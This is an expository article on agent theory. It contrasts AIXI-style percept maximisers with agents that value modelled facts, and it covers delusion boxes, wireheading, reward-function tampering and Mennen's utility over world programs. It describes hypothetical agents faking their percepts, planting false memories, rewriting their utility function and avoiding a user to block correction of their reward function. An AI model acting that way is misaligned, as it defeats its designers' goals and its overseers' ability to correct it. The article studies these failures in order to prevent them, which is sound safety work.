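# Planning over modelled facts rather than expected percepts

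## How an agent that scores its percepts works

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that exchanges signals with its surroundings and chooses what to send in order to reach a goal. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, a formula that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI ranks its options by the signals it expects to receive in return. Many goals concern facts about the world instead. A person who wants a forest to survive wants the trees to stand whether or not anyone looks at them, so an agent with that goal would have to rank its options by what happens to the trees. Since at least 2011, researchers have tried to define agents that plan for such facts, usually starting from AIXI.

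An agent such as a robot vacuum cleaner performs one action in each cycle, for example driving to another room or changing its suction. Its environment, the flat and everything in it, then returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The observation might be the readings of the bump and dust sensors. The reward is a number that rates how things are going, such as one point for each gram of dust the sensor registers. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for any history. A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, and the agent prefers the policy with the highest expected utility. In AIXI, the utility is the sum of the rewards. An agent whose utility function takes only percepts as input, as AIXI's does, is a percept maximiser.

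The agent receives its goal as a reward signal, through the same channel as its observations. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, explain that building a goal into the agent would restrict it to that goal, while stating the goal in words would require an agent that already understands language. A reward signal avoids both problems, just as a trainer can use the same treats to teach a dog many tricks. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives the more practical reason that people will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate to it what is good and bad.

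### Solomonoff induction

To compare actions, an agent must predict what will follow from them. AIXI's method of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general way to forecast a sequence of data. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the simplest case, in which a predictor receives one bit per turn and must give the probability that the next bit is 1.

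The hypotheses are programs. Fix a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and take every program that prints bits on it. Each one amounts to a complete guess about the data. A program of length *l* bits gets the weight 2^-*l*, so every extra bit halves the weight. The number has a simple origin. If coin flips supply the machine's input, a particular program of *l* bits turns up with probability 2^-*l*. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives the prior probability of a string *x* as the chance that the machine's output then begins with *x*:

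$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over the programs *p* whose output on the machine *U* starts with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p*. The formula is a form of Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Soares adds a counting argument for this preference: there are 2^*N* possible *N*-bit explanations, so any single long one can have only a small share of the total.

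When a new bit arrives, the predictor drops every program that printed a different bit in that position or stopped before reaching it. The remaining programs keep their weights. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

For example, a predictor might use three programs, with invented lengths. A 4-bit program prints 0 forever, a 6-bit program prints 01 over and over, and a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/16, 1/64 and 1/512. If the first bit is 0, all three programs match it. If the second is 1, the predictor discards the all-zeros program, although it had the largest weight. After 0101, the other two programs still match, and their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the predictor gives a probability of 8/9 that the next bit is 0 and 1/9 that it is 1.

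Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever some computable probability distribution generates the data. He showed that the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all turns, have an expected total of at most ½ ln 2 times *K*, plus a constant. Here *K* is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true distribution, which is the length of the shortest program for it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 347 plus the constant, however long the sequence runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. However, no computer can carry out the procedure exactly.

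### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor has no influence on its data. AIXI does, so each of its hypotheses is a world program: a program that takes the agent's actions as input and gives the agent's percepts as output. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

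- *k* is the current cycle and *m* is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- *a*, *o* and *r* are an action, an observation and a reward, each with the number of its cycle.
- *q* is a world program, ℓ(*q*) is its length, and *U* is the universal machine that runs it on the actions.
- The sum on the far right collects the weights of all world programs that, for these actions, output exactly these percepts. Since the early percepts are the ones the agent has really received, programs that contradict the history drop out here.
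- The square bracket holds the utility: the total reward from now to the end.
- Each remaining Σ averages over the percepts that could arrive in one cycle, and each max picks the best action for one cycle. The arg max at the front returns the action itself.

The order of the max and Σ signs follows the order of events. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has two cycles left and can spend each in the hall or the kitchen. Only two world programs still fit its history, and both give a reward of 0.4 for each visit to the hall. For each visit to the kitchen, the clean-kitchen program, which is 10 bits long, gives 0, and the dirty-kitchen program, which is 11 bits long, gives 1. The clean-kitchen program is one bit shorter, so it has twice the weight and a probability of 2/3, compared with 1/3 for the dirty-kitchen program.

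The calculation begins with the last cycle. If the robot has gone to the kitchen and received 1, only the dirty-kitchen program remains possible, and the best last action is to stay there for another 1. If it received 0 in the kitchen, only the clean-kitchen program remains possible, and the best last action is to go to the hall for 0.4. If it went to the hall first, it has learned nothing, because both programs output 0.4 there. In that case, a kitchen visit is worth 1/3 on average, so the hall is better at 0.4.

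One cycle earlier, AIXI averages over the first percept. Going to the kitchen first is worth 1/3 × (1 + 1) + 2/3 × (0 + 0.4), or about 0.93. Going to the hall first is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. AIXI goes to the kitchen, even though the hall offers the higher expected reward in the next cycle, because it can use what it learns there to choose its following move. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AIXI's implicit solution to the exploration problem. The agent needs no separate curiosity bonus, since useful information already raises the reward it can expect later.

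The trip to the kitchen is worthwhile because the alternation in Hutter's formula lets the second action depend on the first percept. Soares summarises AIXI more simply, as an agent that compares whole sequences of actions and starts on the best one. Such an agent would go to the hall, because hall-hall scores 0.8 and no sequence with a kitchen visit scores more than 0.73.

The names "clean-kitchen" and "dirty-kitchen" have not affected the calculation so far. Another world program could describe a spotless kitchen where the dust sensor jams at a high reading whenever the robot enters. If this program outputs the same percepts as the dirty-kitchen program for every sequence of actions, the formula adds their weights together. No later percept can distinguish the two programs, and which one is right makes no difference to how AIXI scores its actions. It does matter to the robot's owner, who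 wants a clean floor.

This follows from the condition under the last sum, which involves only *q*'s output. A program may well represent floors, dust and people in its working memory while it computes the next percept. Hutter gives the environment its own work tape, a scratch memory that the agent cannot read, and nothing on that tape enters the utility. He later remarked that in AIXI "any ontology is implicit in these programs". An ontology here is the set of kinds of things a model uses to describe the world. AIXI can predict well with a model of dust without anyone specifying which part of the model represents the dust.

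A more general utility function does not by itself change this. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from sums of rewards to a wide class of utility functions over interaction histories. A vacuum cleaner with such a function could aim for a long run without bumps, or for a particular pattern on its camera. Its utility would still depend only on the record of what it did and received. A clean floor that left no trace in that record would add no utility. The vacuum cleaner would also lose no utility by using the delusion box, a device from a thought experiment that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs.

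### In what sense AIXI is the best agent

AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. Genewein and colleagues, whose number includes Hutter and his former student Shane Legg, state the claim precisely: no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when Solomonoff's prior supplies the weights. The same average serves as a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure gives an agent *A* the score

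$$LH(A)=\sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A)$$

where *M* runs over computable environments, ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M* in bits, and *R*<sub>*M*</sub>(*A*) is the total reward that *A* receives in *M*. The measure admits only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so that no single one can swamp the sum.

AIXI ranks first by construction, so the ranking is only as good as its weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two objections to them. The score depends on the choice of universal machine, and environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine it almost entirely, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The choice of prior can also spoil the agent's behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the "dogmatic prior", which gives great weight to worlds that give zero reward forever once the agent departs from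 a particular policy. An AIXI agent with this prior may never risk departing from that policy, and so may never learn that the rewards would have continued.

Neither objection touches the point about goals. Change the machine or the prior, and both the agent and the measure still count rewards received.

### Why the field begins with unlimited computing power

AIXI is an unbounded agent, meaning that the formula defining its behaviour may require unlimited computing power. Attempts to make it practical have had modest results. Hutter's limited version, AIXItl, outperforms any agent with a program of at most *l* bits and a time limit of *t*, but its own computing time grows as *t* · 2^*l*. A looser approximation learned Tic-Tac-Toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker from scratch. Genewein and colleagues grant that modern AI arguably owes its progress mainly to other sources, and they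 compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a recipe for a combustion engine.

The reason to start there anyway is that some problems stay hard even with unlimited computing power. It would make perfect chess trivial, as Hutter points out, since a program could search every line of play, but it would not do so for driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has yet defined those problems exactly. The AI Alignment Forum article *unbounded analysis* turns this into a test. Someone who cannot state a program that would solve a problem in principle is confused about what solving it involves, and someone who could not solve it with infinite computing power cannot solve it with less. The article's example is Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote about a supposed chess-playing machine in the 1830s but had no notion of a search tree, so a faster computer would not have helped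 him.

An unbounded definition is therefore meant to settle what the agent is trying to do, ignoring how much computation that would take. Because the definition is fixed, critics can work out what AIXI would do in a given situation, and a defender cannot reply that the designer had something else in mind. Solomonoff's formal problem statement also produced tools, including Kolmogorov complexity, that proved useful well beyond the original problem, and Soares expects a similar benefit from other statements of this kind.

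Describing a program that would need an infinite computer is useful when the confusion is about the goal itself, as it is with goals about the world outside the agent's percepts. An engineer who already has working software for a robotic car would learn little from such a program for driving one.

### The glider challenge

In 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, posed a very small version of this problem. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, which all update together at each step according to how many of their neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The challenge is to specify an agent that makes gliders. The specification may assume unlimited computing power but may not fix in advance the ontology in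 which the agent models its world.

Without the last condition, the task would be easy to state. A programmer who knows that the world is a grid can write a routine that counts the gliders in it and use the count as the utility. But AIXI's hypotheses include every world program, and a program can output the right percepts without storing a grid. It might keep a list of the coordinates of live cells, or track each glider as a single object with rules for collisions. A routine written for the grid would return nonsense when applied to either. The diamond maximiser, an imagined agent that wants as much diamond as possible to exist, has the same problem with atoms instead of cells.

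One could give AIXI a camera and a reward for each glider on the screen. AIXI would then maximise gliders on the screen, whereas Yudkowsky asked for an agent that behaves as if it wanted the gliders themselves. He considered the problem unsolved. One reader replied that it might be better to look for a proof of impossibility, since spreading belief over all possible models might prevent an agent from caring about anything in the world.

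## Caring about facts instead of percepts

If the programmer may supply the agent's representation of the world, which the glider challenge forbids, a standard model of decision-making can express a goal about that world. What matters then is the input to the agent's utility function. There are four candidates:

- Percepts: the function scores what the agent receives, as AIXI's sum of rewards does.
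- Whole histories: the function scores the full sequence of actions and percepts, so the same percept can count differently depending on what the agent did to get it.
- Later beliefs: the function scores how probable the agent will find it, at some later time, that the world is as it should be.
- World states: the function scores the state of the world as the agent's model represents it.

A modelled fact is a feature of the world that the model represents, such as the dust under a sofa, whether or not the agent will ever observe it. A fact maximiser is an agent whose utility function takes world states as input.

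### A lamp, a camera and a photo

Suppose a robot watches a lamp through a camera. The camera reads "bright" if the lamp is on or a bright photo covers the lens, and "dark" otherwise. The lamp is now off, the lens is clear, and the robot has one action left. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on with probability 0.8. Pasting the photo over the lens always makes the camera read "bright", but the lamp stays off.

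This is a small partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is the usual model for an agent that cannot see everything. A POMDP consists of:

- a set of states, which here are the four combinations of lamp on or off and lens clear or covered, with a probability for each state at the start
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), which give the chance that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*
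- an observation rule *O*(*s*), which gives the percept in each state (in general it may involve chance)
- a number for each state that rates how good it is.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The model doesn't limit how much a state can contain. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) suggest that a state could consist of the positions of dirt and obstacles for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the physical state of the entire universe for an agent that acts in the wider world.

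Let *u* give 1 point for the reading "bright" and *v* give 1 point for a lamp that is on. The two expected scores of an action are

$$\text{percept score}(a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,u(O(s'))\qquad\qquad \text{fact score}(a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The switch is worth 0.8 to both robots. The photo is worth 1 to the percept maximiser, so it pastes the photo, but 0 to the fact maximiser, so it presses the switch. Both robots use the same model and agree on every prediction, including that the photo would make the camera read "bright", but the fact maximiser's score does not depend on the reading. Without the photo, both robots would press the switch, and an observer could not tell them apart.

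The fact maximiser still benefits from its camera. Suppose it has two actions left, only the lamp's final state counts, and each press flips the lamp with probability 0.8. With a clear lens, the robot can press once, look, and press again only if the reading is dark. The lamp then ends up on with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. With a covered lens, every reading is bright, so the robot cannot tell whether the first press worked. A second press would probably turn the lamp off, so the robot's best plan is to press once and stop, which gives 0.8. A clear lens is worth 0.16 to the robot, even though the robot assigns no value to any reading.

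Between actions, the robot keeps track of a probability *b*(*s*) for each state, known as its belief state. After action *a* and percept *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;P(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The expected value of the fact is the sum of *b*(*s*)*v*(*s*) over all states. Planning for facts therefore needs no new theory once someone has listed the states and marked those in which the lamp is on. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) makes the same point about chess, where the designer knows the environment completely and can write the utility function in terms of the model from the start.

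### Histories as a substitute for facts

A utility function over histories can produce the same behaviour without mentioning the lamp. It could give 1 point for the history "press the switch, see bright" and 0 for every other history. The switch is then worth 0.8 and the photo is worth 0. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, see this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, because the agent's actions can be part of the goal and the designer can therefore withhold points for a good percept that the agent faked.

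In 2019, Everitt and colleagues showed that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy performs the task reliably. The function rewards the agent for as long as it follows that policy. In their example, an agent should push a diamond into a goal area on a grid, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees there. The agent can step on a special tile that adds a fake diamond to its view. A history-based reward function prevents this if it rewards the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping. However, a designer who already knows the right steps could program them directly, which would usually be easier.

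There is a more general recipe for a designer who knows the POMDP. For each complete history *h*, let the utility be the average value of the fact, given that history:

$$U(h)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid h)\,v(s)$$

The average of this function over the histories that a policy may produce equals the expected value of *v*, so a history maximiser using it ranks all policies exactly as the fact maximiser does. Hibbard's proposal for agents that learn their models uses an average of this kind. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) raises the objection that even a whole history contains only what the agent can see. For a known model, the recipe addresses this objection by using *v* and the probabilities of the states, so the designer must still be able to specify which states contain a lit lamp.

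For an agent with an unlimited life, a utility function over histories must also be continuous, which means that events far enough in the future can change the total utility only by a tiny amount. Wyeth and Hutter require this to rule out cases where no best policy exists. In their example, an agent can press a button once to gain a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, where *t* is the cycle in which it presses. Waiting one more cycle always gains more, but waiting forever gains nothing, so there is no best time to press.

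### The delusion box

The photo is a simple case of the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the environment into an inner environment, where the real events happen, and a box between it and the agent. Every action consists of a move in the inner environment and a program for the box. The box runs this program on each observation from the inner environment and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot penalize the agent for choosing another one.

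Ring and Orseau considered four agents, all patterned on AIXI but with different utility functions:

- The reinforcement-learning agent collects rewards between 0 and 1. It programs the box to deliver a reward of 1 in every cycle.
- The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and every cycle of delay halves the score. It programs the box to show those observations as quickly as possible.
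- The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It programs the box to produce a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, counted by their prior weight. It does not use the box all the time, because the output of a program that it wrote itself tells it nothing new about the inner environment.

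Let *p* be the reinforcement-learning agent's probability that its world contains a delusion box, and let *r* be the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least *p* per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box whenever *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower probabilities. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is 2/3. The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. If it can fake its goal in one cycle and would need four to actually achieve it, a probability of 1/8 is enough.

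Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments". Hibbard remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. They depend on the assumption that the agent has explored enough to become confident that the box exists. The inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent is sound under that assumption. The argument for the knowledge-seeking agent is weaker because it covers only a version that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau merely expect the learning version to behave similarly, and they claim only that the agent will not use the box consistently.

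They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. Hibbard replies that its utility function is very specialised, whereas people want to build agents for many different purposes. A knowledge-seeking robot would look behind the photo, but it would have no reason to leave the lamp on afterwards. None of the four agents is a fact maximiser. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal is a condition on its observations, so the box can satisfy it.

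Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code can only be the original reinforcement-learning agent or a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent can get the maximum reward forever by using the box, so it can lose reward only if its code is replaced. The best reinforcement-learning agent here behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

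### Dewey's alternative to reward

At the same conference, Daniel Dewey (2011) argued in *Learning What to Value* that designers should not build such agents around reward at all. He wrote that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. No human goal matches this one, so very intelligent agents that pursue it would often work at cross-purposes to people.

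Dewey's alternative is the value learner, an agent that maximises a utility function it does not know at first. The designers do not have to state the function. They have to state what counts as evidence about it. For example, a robot might give equal probability to two utility functions, one that values a lit lamp and one that values a dark room, and treat its owner's remarks as evidence for one or the other. As *Value learners and wireheading* describes the design, the agent updates its probabilities for the utility functions from its history of actions and observations. It then chooses the policy *π* with the highest value of

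$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid \pi)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The first sum runs over possible histories and the second over possible utility functions. The formula scores each history *h* by the probabilities the agent would hold after it. A robot might therefore gain from an experience that convinced it that its owner wants whatever is easiest to provide.

### Facts and later beliefs

The same worry arises for a robot whose utility is its own later belief that the lamp is on. It looks as if this robot should deceive itself, but a Bayesian agent with an intact memory cannot expect to gain by doing so. Let *L* be the fact that the lamp is on. If the robot takes action *a* and then updates on its percept *o*, the belief it expects to hold afterwards is

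$$\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,P(L\mid a,o)=\sum_{o}P(L,o\mid a)=P(L\mid a)$$

By the law of total expectation, the robot's average later belief that the lamp is on equals the probability it now assigns to the lamp being on later. If the robot pastes the photo, it sees a bright reading but remembers pasting the photo, so its belief that the lamp is on is 0. If it presses the switch, it will become certain that the lamp is on with probability 0.8 and certain that it is off with probability 0.2, so its average later belief is 0.8. The robot therefore presses the switch, as the fact maximiser does. The same holds for any function *v* of the world state, as long as the robot scores a future by the expected value of *v* under its later beliefs.

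The result depends on scoring this expected value. Suppose the utility function instead gave 1 point whenever the robot's later belief that the lamp was on exceeded 0.75. After pressing the switch, the robot would already assign probability 0.8 to the lamp being on. Shutting its camera off would then guarantee the point, while looking would give it only a 0.8 chance, so the robot would prefer not to look.

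The result also depends on accurate memory. Suppose the robot has a third option, which is to paste the photo and replace its memory of doing so with a false memory of pressing the switch. It would then see a bright reading, remember pressing the switch, and be certain that the lamp is on. The robot can predict all of this before it acts. If it scores futures by its later belief, this option gets 1, which beats the 0.8 for actually pressing the switch. If it scores them by its present model, which predicts that the lamp will be off, this option gets 0. The law of total expectation still holds, but it no longer applies to the later belief, because the robot forms that belief by updating on an action it never took.

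The expected scores for the four inputs are:

| Input to the utility function | Press the switch | Paste the photo | Paste the photo and plant a false memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percepts | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole history | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Later belief | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| World state | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The row for whole histories uses the function that rewards only "press the switch, see bright" and assumes that its input is the true history. If its input were the robot's altered memory, the last entry would be 1.

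Forgetting alone does not necessarily have this effect. Suppose the robot erases its memory of the photo but still knows that it pastes photos and forgets them. It would take a bright reading as a sign of a photo, and its belief in the lamp would stay at 0. The gain comes from the robot's later self trusting a record that its present self knows is false.

The law similarly protects a value learner. If the right utility function is a fixed fact that the agent cannot influence, and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, then the probability it expects to assign to each utility function later equals the one it assigns now. But the designers supply the rule for interpreting evidence and may get it wrong. The rule might treat a nod from the owner as proof that she wants a dark room, even when the robot got the nod by asking a misleading question. The robot could then expect a perfect score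 for asking the question and leaving the lamp off.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) deals with this by restricting the agent's choices. The agent scores futures using the probabilities it will later assign to the utility functions, but it may take only actions that pass a consistency test, which ensures that these probabilities do not shift on average. A single observation can still shift them, so the agent can learn. The paper proves that this agent does not wirehead, or take control of its own reward signal. This protection works only if the agent cannot take the forbidden actions, whereas an agent that judged futures by its present beliefs would not want to take them.

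### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent may be able to change its utility function as well as its memory. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it chooses to use this command depends on how it evaluates the future.

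A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that replacing this function with a constant 1 is optimal for the agent, which then no longer cares how it plays. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function, but predicts its later moves as if changing itself had no effect on them. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may ruin itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but predicts its later moves correctly. It foresees that a successor satisfied with every position would lose games. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever changes this agent makes to itself, its later actions remain optimal by its original utility function. The proof assumes that the changes do not directly affect the percepts the agent receives.

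This settles which utility function evaluates the future, but not what that function takes as input. As Everitt and colleagues point out, their theorem does not stop the agent from altering the chess program so that it reports a win. If the original function scores reported wins, altering the program is a good move by the agent's present standards. Similarly, a realistic percept maximiser will never change its utility function in order to paste the photo, because it does not need to. Ring and Orseau make the related point that an agent could still enter the delusion box even with the safeguard in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial.

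In 2019, Everitt and colleagues treated the two problems separately. An agent can tamper with its reward function, for example by editing the code, or with the function's input, for example by covering a lens. Against changes to the reward function they recommend current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Schmidhuber. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent maximises the first of these sums, and the new agent maximises the second:

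$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Here *k* is the present cycle, *S*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world in cycle *t*, and Θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the setting of the reward function in that cycle. The second sum uses the present setting Θ<sub>*k*</sub> to evaluate every later state, so the agent gains nothing directly from a future setting that gives higher rewards. A robot that judges a planted memory by its present model applies the same principle to beliefs. It can still learn from what it sees, but it doesn't count a future as good merely because a later version of itself will judge it good.

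The agent may still care about its later reward function, because that function will control its later actions. Everitt and colleagues show this in another version of their grid, which contains rocks as well as diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that plans with its current reward function but accounts for future changes to it avoids the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. A third agent also uses its current function, but plans as if that function will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

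An agent that judges outcomes by its present reward function therefore has no motive to deceive itself, but it may have a motive to resist correction. Planning as if the reward function will never change removes that motive too, provided that the function scores only world states and does not directly affect them. If the agent could win someone's cooperation by displaying a different reward function, for example, it would again have a reason to alter its own.

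In both versions of the formula, the reward function receives the true state *S*<sub>*t*</sub>. A real robot can't access the true state, so Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards that depend on the agent's belief state, an approach they credit to Hibbard. This brings back the problem of later beliefs, which a change in the agent's predictive model can cause even without a false memory. One model might represent a 90% probability of the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these numbers in a fixed order would then reward the opposite behaviour. The remedy is again to plan with the current predictive model, using it to compute all the imagined future beliefs.

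The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. For the robot with the lamp this is easy, because the programmer listed the four states and knows which number belongs to which state. A model the agent has learned itself, for example in a neural network, has no such labels.

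## A brute-force agent with a utility function over world programs

AIXI is an extreme case of an agent with unlabelled models. Its hypotheses include every world program, so no programmer could go through them in advance and mark the states in which a lamp is on. In *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, Alex Mennen (2012) proposed giving the whole program to the utility function and letting the function find the lamp. This changes one part of AIXI's formula and turns AIXI into a fact maximiser. The definition is brute force because the agent still considers every program and the utility function must be able to rate any of them.

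Mennen was responding to Anja's *Universal agents and utility functions*, which replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over whole histories. Such a function can penalise tampering, but Mennen objected that the agent would exploit any flaw in the rules against tampering. The rules would have to be perfect, and the formula doesn't show how to write them.

### Moving the utility inside the sum

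Let *e*<sub>*i*</sub> be the percept in cycle *i*, and let *q*(*a*<sub>1:*m*</sub>) be the percepts that the world program *q* outputs when it receives the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub>. In AIXI's formula, the total reward in square brackets multiplies a sum over world programs. All the programs in that sum output the same percepts and therefore the same rewards, so Mennen can move the bracket inside the sum without changing any of the values:

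$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Now the utility stands next to an individual program, and he can replace the rewards with a function of that program and the actions:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}U(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

These two inputs are enough because a world program is deterministic. Running *q* on the actions reproduces every percept and every intermediate state of the program's working memory. *U* can depend on any of this, including a region of the tape that never affects the output. Chance events don't need separate treatment because, for every possible sequence of coin flips, there is a program with those results written into its code.

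AIXI is the special case in which *U* adds up the rewards in *q*'s output, and Anja's agent is the case in which *U* depends only on the actions and percepts. Mennen later noted that Hay had presented a similar formula in 2005.

Mennen assumes that *U* is bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed numbers. Without a bound, the sum may not converge. Suppose that *U* counts lit lamps and that for every length ℓ there is an ℓ-bit program whose world contains 4^ℓ lit lamps. Each such program adds 4^ℓ × 2^-ℓ = 2^ℓ to the sum, so the total is infinite. A bounded function such as 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* lit lamps avoids this, but an agent that uses it values each additional lamp less than the one before.

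### A kitchen with a jammed sensor

The formula keeps AIXI's hypotheses and their weights, so both agents make the same predictions, but they can still choose differently. In the earlier example, the robot vacuum cleaner has two cycles left. Every hypothesis gives 0.4 for a visit to the hall. For each visit to the kitchen, the clean-kitchen program (10 bits) gives 0 and the dirty-kitchen program (11 bits) gives 1. We can add a third program, also 11 bits, in which the kitchen is spotless but the dust sensor jams at a reading of 1 there. The three programs then have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, respectively.

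AIXI adds up readings, so it treats the dirty kitchen and the jammed sensor alike. If it goes to the kitchen first, it has an even chance of reading 1 and staying for another 1, and an even chance of reading 0 and moving to the hall for 0.4. This plan is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Two visits to the hall are worth 0.8, so AIXI goes to the kitchen.

Let *U* be the amount of dust the robot actually removes, and let the hall readings be accurate. The same plan now scores 0.4 in the clean-kitchen program, 2 in the dirty-kitchen program and 0 in the program with the jammed sensor. Its expected utility is 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.7. No other plan that includes the kitchen does better, so Mennen's agent goes to the hall, which has an expected utility of 0.8.

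Mennen concludes that this agent is in no danger of wireheading. In the comments, Anja replies that this only restates the problem, since the designer must still specify which combinations of programs and actions contain delusion boxes. Anja's objection is too strong if *U* measures the right thing. A function that correctly counts lit lamps gives a score of 0 to a program with a delusion box and a dark room because the room is dark, so it needs no rule about boxes. But Anja is right that the designer still faces the difficulty when specifying *U*, and Mennen doesn't explain how anyone could write a function that finds lamps in an arbitrary program.

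### An agent with no last cycle

The formula assumes a last cycle *m*. For agents without one, Hutter has AIXI look a finite number of cycles ahead and moves this limit to a later cycle as time passes. Mennen objects that *U* needs all the actions in order to determine everything that happens, and a finite limit leaves out the later actions. A moving limit can also lead the agent to abandon its plans, because it optimises for a different stretch of time in each cycle.

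He therefore lets the agent consider complete policies for an infinite life:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\;\sup_{p}\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{<k})=e_{<k}}U(q,a^{pq}_{1:\infty})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *p* ranges over the policies that match the agent's past actions and choose *a*<sub>*k*</sub> next, and *a*<sup>*pq*</sup><sub>1:∞</sub> is the infinite sequence of actions *p* takes when interacting with *q*. Mennen uses the supremum (sup), the smallest number that no policy's score exceeds, instead of a maximum because there may be no best policy.

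His counterexample is the button that Wyeth and Hutter also use, which is worth 1 − 1/*n* if the agent first presses it in cycle *n*. Waiting always makes a higher score possible, so the formula selects waiting in every cycle, and the agent never presses the button and scores 0.

Mennen fixes this by requiring *U* to be continuous in the actions. If a series of action sequences agrees with a given sequence for longer and longer, their utilities must converge to that sequence's utility. The button violates this condition because pressing it later and later gives utilities that approach 1, but never pressing it gives 0.

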